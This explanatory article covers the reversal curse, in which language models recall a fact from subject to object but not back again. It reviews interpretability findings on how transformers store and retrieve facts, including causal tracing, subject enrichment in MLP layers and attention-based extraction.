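# Why language models store facts under the subject and cannot look them up from the object

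## The failure, and the parts of a language model it involves

The reversal curse is a failure in which a language model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. It affects autoregressive models, which produce text by predicting each piece from the pieces before it. Most chatbots, including ChatGPT, use such models. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when asked who her son was, it failed to name Tom Cruise.

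Facts of this sort have three parts. In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the subject is Tom Cruise, the relation is "mother" and the object is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A forward query supplies the subject and requires the object as the answer, and a reverse query does the opposite. The labels come from the training sentence, so Mary Lee Pfeiffer remains the object even in a question that begins with her name. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) follows the same rule but calls the subject the source and the object the target.

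*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact requires changing the relation as well as swapping the names. The reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", not "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise". In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) write a fact as $(s, r, o)$ and its reverse as $(o, r^{-1}, s)$, where $r^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. A model that has mastered reversal and learned to give $o$ a high probability after $s$ and $r$ should also give $s$ a high probability after $o$ and $r^{-1}$.

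### The 2023 experiments

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure and tested it on invented facts, because few people outside the laboratories know in which orders the training text stated real ones. The team had GPT-4 invent people and a description of each, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts (continued its training on a small set of texts). Thirty of the facts always put the name first and another thirty always put the description first, each in thirty paraphrases. A third set of thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, in case the model could learn from them that facts hold in both directions.

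When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts in the description-first set and the right description for 50.0% in the name-first set. The second score is lower partly because the test required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match than names. When the question reversed the order of training, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0% respectively. Each set serves as a control for the other. The model could produce an invented name from a description, since it almost always did so when the description had come first in training, but it failed when the name had always come first.

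A model that scores zero could still have learned to make the correct name more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by comparing the log-probability of the correct name, given its description, with that of a random name from the same data, in twelve fine-tuned models (four sizes, three random seeds each). None showed a significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, and in eleven of the twelve runs the random name was slightly more likely. The output probabilities therefore gave no evidence that training in one direction had any effect in the other.

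Yet GPT-3 reverses a fact easily when the prompt contains it. When the statement came before the question and the prompt included three worked examples, models of every size scored 100% or close to it. The failure occurs with facts that the model must recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests whether the models simply have a poor grasp of inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on text about invented families. The text described most families in both directions but some in only one, for instance that A is the father of B. Under good training settings, the models still answered "who is the son of A?" with B more than 95% of the time. That question replaces "father" with "son" but still runs from A to B. When the query ran from B to A, accuracy dropped sharply.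 The drop came from the order of the names and had little to do with the meaning of the relation word.

The evidence from real people is less clear-cut. Berglund and colleagues took 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child–parent pairs. When they gave it each parent and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time. Comparing these figures understates the gap, because the second question covered only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The 33% also reflects lenient scoring, since one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the reverse score. Base versions of Meta's Llama-1, which had no such training,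 were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents differs a good deal from the original training of a large model. For evidence on the original training, Berglund and colleagues could point to parallel work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training examples had influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that put the two names in the order of the query had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. The gap has also persisted since 2023. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5, without step-by-step reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked forward questions and 74% when asked reverse ones.

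Berglund and colleagues only sketched a possible cause. Training on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. The same update may not add information about A to the representation of B, even though that would make sense, because the update depends only on how well the model predicted B after A, not on any future need to get from B to A. Testing an explanation like this requires knowing what a representation physically is and what information it can come to contain.

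### Hidden states and what the layers add to them

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Washington" may begin with the token "Wash"). The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in older models. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up that token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J, another open model whose internals researchers have often studied, has 28. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

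Each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some scaling terms:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The final hidden state is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum as a channel between layers, where whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equation for current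 models.

The MLP part works on each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give its formula in a form that suits the study of facts. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$m = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Every unit $u$ in the layer has a key $k_u$ and a value $v_u$, both vectors learned in training. When the hidden state $x$ lines up with the key, the function $g$ returns a large number and the layer adds a large amount of the value. Otherwise it adds little or none. In this sense an MLP layer is a memory with thousands of entries, where each key is a trigger and each value is the content it retrieves.

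Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the positions it can attend to and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average what those positions hold, multiplies the result by its own matrix, and adds it to the current position. Separate learned parameters determine which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them.

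After the last layer the model projects the hidden state onto the vocabulary. It multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per token, which gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W\, x_i^{L})$$

Researchers can apply the same projection to a hidden state at an intermediate layer to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this projection, and others train a separate output matrix. Elhage and colleagues warn against thinking of the output matrix as the reverse of the embedding. Their smallest example is a model with no layers, which can only store how likely each token is to follow another. It can record that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the two matrices are separate, how often "Barack" follows "Obama" is another entry,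 which the first does not determine.

### What the causal mask allows at the object

In an autoregressive model a head at position $i$ can draw only on positions up to and including $i$. The model enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which leaves that position with a weight of exactly zero. This is the causal mask. It allows training to test a prediction at every token of a sentence at once, with no risk that the answer leaks back from the next word. (Models that learn by filling in hidden words can do much better on reverse queries; Coda-Forno and colleagues measured accuracy near zero for ordinary next-token training and well above it for masked training.)

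In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "Cruise" comes before "Mary", so the mask prevents the hidden state at "Cruise" from using the mother's name. If that hidden state still helps the model predict "Mary", the weights must have supplied the connection. At "Pfeiffer", attention can retrieve "Tom Cruise" from a few words earlier, so the hidden state there can connect the two names even if the weights don't store the connection.

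The reverse query "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" takes that source away. Tom Cruise appears nowhere in the prompt, and every hidden state over the name depends on two things only, the tokens of the name and the model's weights $\theta$:

$$x^{\ell}_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = f_{\ell}(\text{Mary},\ \text{Lee},\ \text{Pfeiffer};\ \theta)$$

Any information about Tom Cruise in that vector has to come from $\theta$. But if the prompt also mentions him, an experimenter who detects information about him at "Pfeiffer" may have found only information copied from the prompt, so a fair test has to present the object without its subject.

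The mask also prevents the tokens of the name from attending to the words after it, so the hidden states over "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are identical whether the prompt goes on to ask for her son, her husband or her birthplace. Either those states already encode the link to Tom Cruise, or the model has to construct it at a later position from the name and the relation together.

### Objects with one subject and objects with many

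Some reverse queries have no single right answer, so a model that doesn't give the expected one has not necessarily failed. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sorts relations by how many subjects and objects they can connect.

| Relation | Fact as trained | Reverse query | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Paris is the capital of France | The capital of France is | Paris |
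| One-to-many | Apple developed the iPhone | The iPhone's developer is | Apple |
| Many-to-one | *The Trial* is by Kafka | Kafka has written | *The Trial*, *The Castle*, *The Metamorphosis* and others |
| Many-to-many | Tom Cruise acted in *Top Gun* | The cast of *Top Gun* includes | Dozens of actors |

For the last two kinds, Xu and colleagues ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*. Wang and Sun avoid the difficulty by testing only one-to-one relations. Berglund and colleagues avoid it with their invented people, since each description was meant to fit one person. Their questions about celebrities can have several right answers because siblings share a parent, so the prompt asked for any child of the parent, and the team drew ten answers each time in case a sibling came up first. Some of the GPT-4 answers counted as wrong may still name siblings.

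Whether a relation is one-to-one also seems to matter inside the model. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes a pattern in GPT-2 Medium where the entity in the question ranks highly in the projected hidden state first, and the answer ranks highly in later layers. The pattern appeared in three further one-to-one tasks but in none of the three tasks with other kinds of relation. One-to-one facts are the informative case for the reversal curse because only one answer fits. If a model was trained on "Paris is the capital of France" and its hidden state for "France" does not lead to Paris, that needs explaining, whereas there is no reason to expect that hidden state to single out one of France's many towns.

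A pointer to the subject would be information in the object's hidden state that identifies the subject, comes from the weights rather than the prompt, and can be used by later layers. The flat probabilities in the experiment on invented people show that no such information reached the output. They do not show whether the hidden state over the object lacked a pointer or held some trace of the subject that the rest of the model could not turn into an answer.

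## How the subject's last token comes to hold its attributes

In a forward query such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the prompt doesn't contain the city, so the model has to recall it from its weights. Much of this recall happens through a process called subject enrichment, in which the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name gradually accumulates information about the subject.

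### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each prompt:

1. **Clean run.** GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the hidden state at every token and layer.
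2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the other words alone. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. Little remains to identify the building, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. **Restored run.** They add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the hidden state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

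If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, that one hidden state carries information that the noise had destroyed and that the rest of the model can turn into the answer. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the object in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise, and the indirect effect of the hidden state $x_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, are then

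$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(x_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The probability of the right object averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they reported a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring hidden states made a large difference at the end of the prompt, in the upper layers, and at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state there, and restoring that state restores the answer completely. At the subject's last token, restoring the hidden state at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed, although the noise still affected every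 other token of the name.

To find out whether the MLP or attention layers were responsible, the team restored their outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer did almost nothing, which suggests that the information accumulates over many layers, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time.

| What the team restored | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
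|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 |

MLP layers therefore dominate at the subject, while attention matters more at the end of the prompt. To test the role of the MLP layers further, researchers restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Hidden states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such pattern. This may be because a low-layer state identifies the subject, but the middle MLP layers must convert that identity into a form the rest of the model can use, a step already complete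 in the higher-layer states.

Sometimes an earlier token in the subject is the decisive one. When GPT-2 XL recalls which company makes Windows Media Player, the important lookup happens at "Windows", presumably because that word alone suggests Microsoft. The results also depend on using enough noise, because with much weaker noise the model still answers well and there is little to restore. But also corrupting words after the subject barely changed the results.

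### The same site in newer models

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early MLP site at the last subject token in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Qwen2.5-7B also showed a smaller effect from attention in the early layers.

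The role of attention is less clear in Qwen models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar early MLP effect, but in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. When the team restored the clean state but replaced the output of the most important attention layers with its corrupted version, recovery in Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they did the same to MLP layers. Yet setting the outputs of early attention layers to zero made most Qwen models produce far fewer words related to the subject.

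Choe and colleagues trust the last test more, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. How Qwen models divide the work between attention and MLP layers remains unsettled. Either way, the work happens at the subject's last token, where attention may assemble the name from its pieces but cannot copy an answer that the prompt does not contain.

The early site seems to require a name in text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both sites in every language model it tested, using a related method. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the late site was active. These models still contain the early MLP layers that retrieve facts from names, but an image of the entity apparently does not trigger the lookup. Whether a model can retrieve a fact therefore depends on the form in which the entity reaches these layers, as well as on their weights.

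### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

The idea that MLP layers retrieve stored content predates causal tracing. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer's weighted sum of values in matrix form, leaving out constant terms:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

Here each row of $K$ is a key, each row of $V$ is the matching value, and $f$ sets negative matches to zero.

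To test whether the keys and values hold anything meaningful, the team picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

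The values were harder to interpret. The team projected each value onto the vocabulary to get its top token, then checked whether that token came next in the text that best matched the value's key. In the upper layers it did up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. In the lower layers it almost never did, possibly because those layers write information in a form that the output projection cannot decode until later layers process it.

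A layer's output is a blend of many values, not a single value for Seattle retrieved by a single key for the Space Needle. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the whole layer differed from the top token of every individual value.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the layer's second matrix as a single memory. They take the whole pattern of activations $f(xK^{\top})$ as one key $k$, and the whole output as one value $v$, so that

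$$W k = v$$

where $W$ is the second matrix (the transpose of $V$ above). At the last token of "The Space Needle", $k$ identifies the building and $v$ carries properties of it, including its location. One matrix can hold many such pairs, provided that their keys are different enough. The team used this view to rewrite individual facts, although researchers dispute whether causal tracing reveals where a model stores a fact.

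Many current models use a slightly different MLP, with an extra matrix that acts as a gate. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, still describes MLP layers as key-value memories.

### What accumulates at the subject

Causal tracing shows that a hidden state matters without showing what is in it. Geva and colleagues, in their 2023 work on recall, examined the contents in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model answered correctly, and projected the hidden state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring tokens included:

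| Subject | Some of the top-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Iron Man | Marvel, Ultron, comics, armor, Stark |
| Sukarno | Indonesia, government, Jakarta, Thailand, Bangkok |
| Mark Messier | NHL, hockey, Canucks, retired, Toronto |

These words need not include the answer to the query, and some are incorrect. Sukarno was the first president of Indonesia, so "Thailand" and "Bangkok" are related in meaning but are not facts about him. The state also changes with depth. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 were mostly generic, such as "Jr" and "senior", but by layer 35 they were mostly hockey terms.

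To measure this across many subjects, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it by name and collected the words in them, leaving out common words and short fragments. This gave a set $A_s$ of roughly 1,100 tokens. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens, $T_{50}$, that belong to this set:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

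A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 would belong to the set around 2% of the time. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt. The measure is generous because it counts words that merely appear in the same paragraphs as the subject, but that would not explain why the rate is so much higher at the last subject token than at the other positions.

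Some of this information could already have been in the token embeddings, as "Marvel" is easy to associate with "Iron Man". The team therefore applied the same measure to the embeddings of each name. The best single token in a name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the average of all the name's embeddings scored 4.1% and 11.5%. Names often split into fragments that mean little alone. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The layers after the embeddings must identify the name from these fragments and add what the model has learned about the person.

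Knockout experiments show that the subject's attributes come mainly from the early MLP layers. Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Some of the MLP values have recognisable content. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one of the values that contributed most at layer 4 promoted words such as "violin", "opera" and "orchestra".

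These results place enrichment in somewhat earlier layers than causal tracing does. Tracing points to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, but enrichment also depends heavily on the first few. The two methods measure different things, since tracing tracks the probability of one answer and the attributes rate counts any related word. Projection is also less reliable in early layers, where the output matrix may not yet be able to decode the hidden states, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from states becoming easier to decode. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where projection works better.

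### Why enrichment covers more than the question needs

The causal mask prevents the hidden state at "Needle" from depending on the relation that follows it, so the early MLP layers cannot select only the location. Any attribute that later layers get from this position must be there whatever the question is, which is why the model retrieves so many attributes it does not use.

The last token of a subject's name is the natural place to gather its attributes because it is the first position where attention can combine all the name's tokens. It is also usually the first where the subject is unambiguous. At "Space", the name could still be "Space Shuttle" or "Space Invaders".

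Some prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in", so the state over "WWE" could in principle contain only the company's location. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in both relation-first and subject-first prompts, and found that information about the subject reached the end of the prompt at the same layers in both. That result concerns timing and leaves open whether enrichment is narrower when the relation comes first.

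### Reading specific attributes from current models

A high attributes rate shows that the subject's hidden state encodes many related words, but not that it contains the correct answer to each possible question. Probes can test for those answers more directly. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated the model's computation for a relation by applying a linear map plus a constant to the subject's hidden state. For almost half of the relations, the approximation matched the model's answer more than 60% of the time. For others it did poorly, which suggests that the model decodes them in a more complicated way.

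Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, set a harder test on five newer models: two from the Qwen family, two from the Llama family and Phi-4. The earlier maps predicted the model's final hidden state, which the output matrix then decoded. The new probes had to go straight from the subject's hidden state $x_s^{\ell}$ to $w_o$, the row of the output matrix for the first token of the correct object:

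$$M_r\, x_s^{\ell} + b_r \approx w_o$$

The team trained a separate matrix $M_r$ and constant $b_r$ for each relation $r$, on 80% of the subjects, and tested them on the rest. A probe could not succeed by memorising the subjects it had trained on. The researchers then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its row matched the probe's output. They scored the ranking by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

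| Subjects | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Scores improved through the middle layers and then levelled off, which is consistent with gradual enrichment. However, a probe on the input embeddings can already guess some attributes of a person the model knows nothing about, because a name often reveals gender and suggests a country or language. The gain over the embeddings is therefore better evidence of enrichment than the final score, and for programming languages that gain is small.

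The team repeated the test on facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts, and for each model kept only the facts it could recall. In three models, the probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of the facts. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right for 14–18%. Accuracy varied widely by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best probes found the language a person speaks 86% of the time but the place of birth only 35%.

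These results add to the older work by showing that a subject's hidden state often contains the correct value of a particular relation, in a form close to that required for the output, and that this holds in more recent models. They do not show that the models use this information the way the probes do. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as correlational.

They also offer an account of how one vector could hold so many attributes. In their simplest construction, each of $N$ subjects has one attribute for each of $R$ relations, and the subject's embedding is a stack of the attributes' vectors:

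$$x_s = \begin{pmatrix} v_{g_1(s)} \\ \vdots \\ v_{g_R(s)} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $g_r(s)$ is the attribute of $s$ under relation $r$, such as the birthplace. The MLP layer only has to select the block for the given relation, and the length of the vector needs to grow only with $R \log N$. Small models trained on random facts learned a similar arrangement, in which the subject embeddings hold the facts and the MLP selects the attribute. When the team froze such a model and rewrote only its subject embeddings to encode new facts, the model answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining.

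In models whose vectors were too short to hold everything (24 to 48 numbers), 78–84% of wrong answers were a different attribute of the same subject. In these cases, the model had found the right subject but failed to separate its attributes.

This account differs from the one that treats an MLP layer as a table of facts. The two may apply to different parts of a large model, where early MLP layers could build the stack and later layers could select from it. In both accounts, facts are stored in the direction from subject to object. Either the subject's vector holds the objects, or the weights produce them from that vector.

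Training helps explain why the subject's last token comes to hold its attributes. When a model predicts "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", the error signal travels back through attention to "Needle" and adjusts what the model computes there. Every sentence about the building can add to the same representation. But the hidden state over "Needle" also has to help predict the next word, "is". Ravfogel and colleagues saw signs of this conflict in a one-layer model trained on sentences about real entities. Their probes ranked the right answer first 71% of the time from the input embeddings, but only 52% from the layer's output at the subject. They attribute the drop to the need to predict the next word.

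### The missing object position

All of these experiments give the model the subject and score its prediction of the object. Choe and colleagues state that they leave the object out of the input. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, also uses the object only to score the next token. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has no position for "Seattle", so there is no hidden state over that word. The analysis uses "Seattle" only as a row of the output matrix. The experiments give evidence that the state over "Needle" points towards this row, but they do not test what the model computes when "Seattle" is part of the input.

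Nor can researchers settle the matter by running causal tracing on a reverse query that the model fails. Park and Jo express the effect of restoring a state as a share of what the noise removed:

$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Causal tracing is informative only if the clean run gives the right answer a clearly higher probability than the corrupted run does. In the 2023 experiments on invented people, the correct name was no more likely than a random one when the query reversed the order in which the name and description had appeared in training. Adding noise to the rest of the prompt would therefore barely lower the name's probability, and the two runs would differ too little to show whether the object's hidden state contains a pointer to the subject.

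## How attention takes the answer from the subject

In "Beats Music is owned by", subject enrichment gathers information about the company at "Music", but the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at "by". Only attention can carry information between the two positions. Information about the relation must also reach "by", because the causal mask prevents "Music" from attending to "owned". The model can therefore combine the subject and relation only at positions after the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in a diffusion language model, where tokens can attend in both directions, the first attention layer already copies the wording of the relation into the subject's hidden state.

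### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues traced these routes in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with a method called attention knockout. It uses the same kind of masking as the causal mask to stop one position from attending to another, in every head of some layers. If the probability of the answer falls, the model was relying on that route. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that hold the necessary information, and knockout can then show how that information travels.

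If attention is blocked at only one layer, information can still move through a neighbouring layer, so the team blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and repeated the test at every depth. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reached the last position before information about the subject, whether the relation came before or after the subject in the prompt.

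Most of what the subject contributes comes from its last token. When the team blocked every other token of the name, the prediction usually stayed the same, but blocking the last one typically lowered the prediction's probability by 50–100%.

The size of these effects is less certain than their order. In GPT-style models, blocking attention to the first token of the input hurts predictions a lot, whatever that token is, and the subject often comes first. Leaving attention to the first token unblocked reduced the largest loss from blocking the subject from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, it reduced the loss from blocking the relation in layers 5–20 from about 20% to less than 5%. The subject and the relation both still had clear peaks, at different layers.

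Later work has found the same dependence on the subject in other settings. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a similar drop in Mamba models, which use a different mechanism to pass information between tokens. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with English and non-English prompts. In both cases, the subject and the relation reached the last position in layers 10–20, a range too broad to confirm which arrives first.

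### What attention delivers

Knockout shows that something essential passes from the subject to the last position, but not what it is. Geva and colleagues suspected that it was the answer itself. To test this, they took the output $a_N^{\ell}$ of each attention layer at the last position $N$ and projected it onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction:

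$$\arg\max\,(W a_N^{\ell}) = \arg\max\,(p_N)$$

At least one such event occurred for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The events were concentrated in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most. The predictions for these queries fit an account in which attention delivers the finished answer.

However, the answer in an extraction event may not come directly from the subject's position. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL only to 30.2%. In the remaining cases, attention must have obtained the answer elsewhere, perhaps from a later token that already held information about the subject. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced the rate to 31.5%, so the relation matters about as much as the subject.

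The heads do more than copy a word that already stands out. During extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when the team projected the subject's hidden state onto the vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, yet it ranked first in the output of the attention layer. Part of this change comes from the matrix that each head applies to whatever it reads. Geva and colleagues estimated what these matrices link together by testing them on token embeddings:

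$$G_{tu} = e_t^{\top}\, W_{VO}\, e_u$$

Here $W_{VO}$ is the head's matrix, and $G_{tu}$ measures how strongly the head promotes token $u$ when it reads token $t$. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head linked a token in the subject's name to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". These links have a direction, because $G_{tu}$ and $G_{ut}$ are different numbers. One GPT-2 XL head promotes "Chicago" on reading "Illinois" and also "Illinois" on reading "Chicago", but the formula allows a head to have one link without the other.

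Extraction depends partly on enrichment. In one experiment, giving the attention layers a subject state from an early layer instead of the enriched one reduced the extraction rate by up to half. Using early-layer states for the other tokens had a weaker effect, so the relation seems to need little processing before attention can use it. Many extractions still succeeded without full enrichment of the subject, possibly because the attention heads' own matrices supplied the link between subject and answer.

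*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) offers a rival account based on GPT-2. When the prompt asks for a country's capital, two heads in layers 9 and 10 carry the country's name to the last position. In the projected state at that position, the country appears at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. On this account, the model converts the name to the capital at the end of the prompt, after attention has moved it there. The two accounts overlap because one of these heads does part of the conversion. Geva and colleagues also found that MLP layers at the last position promoted the answer in 31.3% of queries. Where the conversion happens probably varies between facts and models.

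### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Geva and colleagues describe a single operation in which the last position, which already holds the relation, selects the matching attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that models mostly reach the answer by adding up separate contributions, many of which could not produce it alone.

Their method relies on the fact that the final hidden state is a sum. Leaving out normalisation, a head $h$ that reads position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of token $o$:

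$$c_{h,j}(o) = \alpha_{h,j}\; w_o \cdot (W_{VO}^{h}\, x_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention weight and $w_o$ is the token's row in the output matrix. Adding these amounts separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens shows which part of the prompt a head draws on to support the answer. The team calls a head a subject head if the subject's sum is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's sum is more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise.

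They applied this mainly to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts on ten relations. The table shows what each component does with "The Colosseum is in the country of" and how much it contributes to the answer's score across all the prompts. It omits several components that lower the score.

| Component | What it promotes | Share of the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
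| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many countries, including Italy | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with Italy favoured | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last position | Many countries, with no preference for Italy | 30% |

Subject heads often promote attributes other than the one requested. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". The output of relation heads depends little on the subject. When researchers swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model was no worse on average at naming the athletes' sports. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, so both kinds of head promote it.

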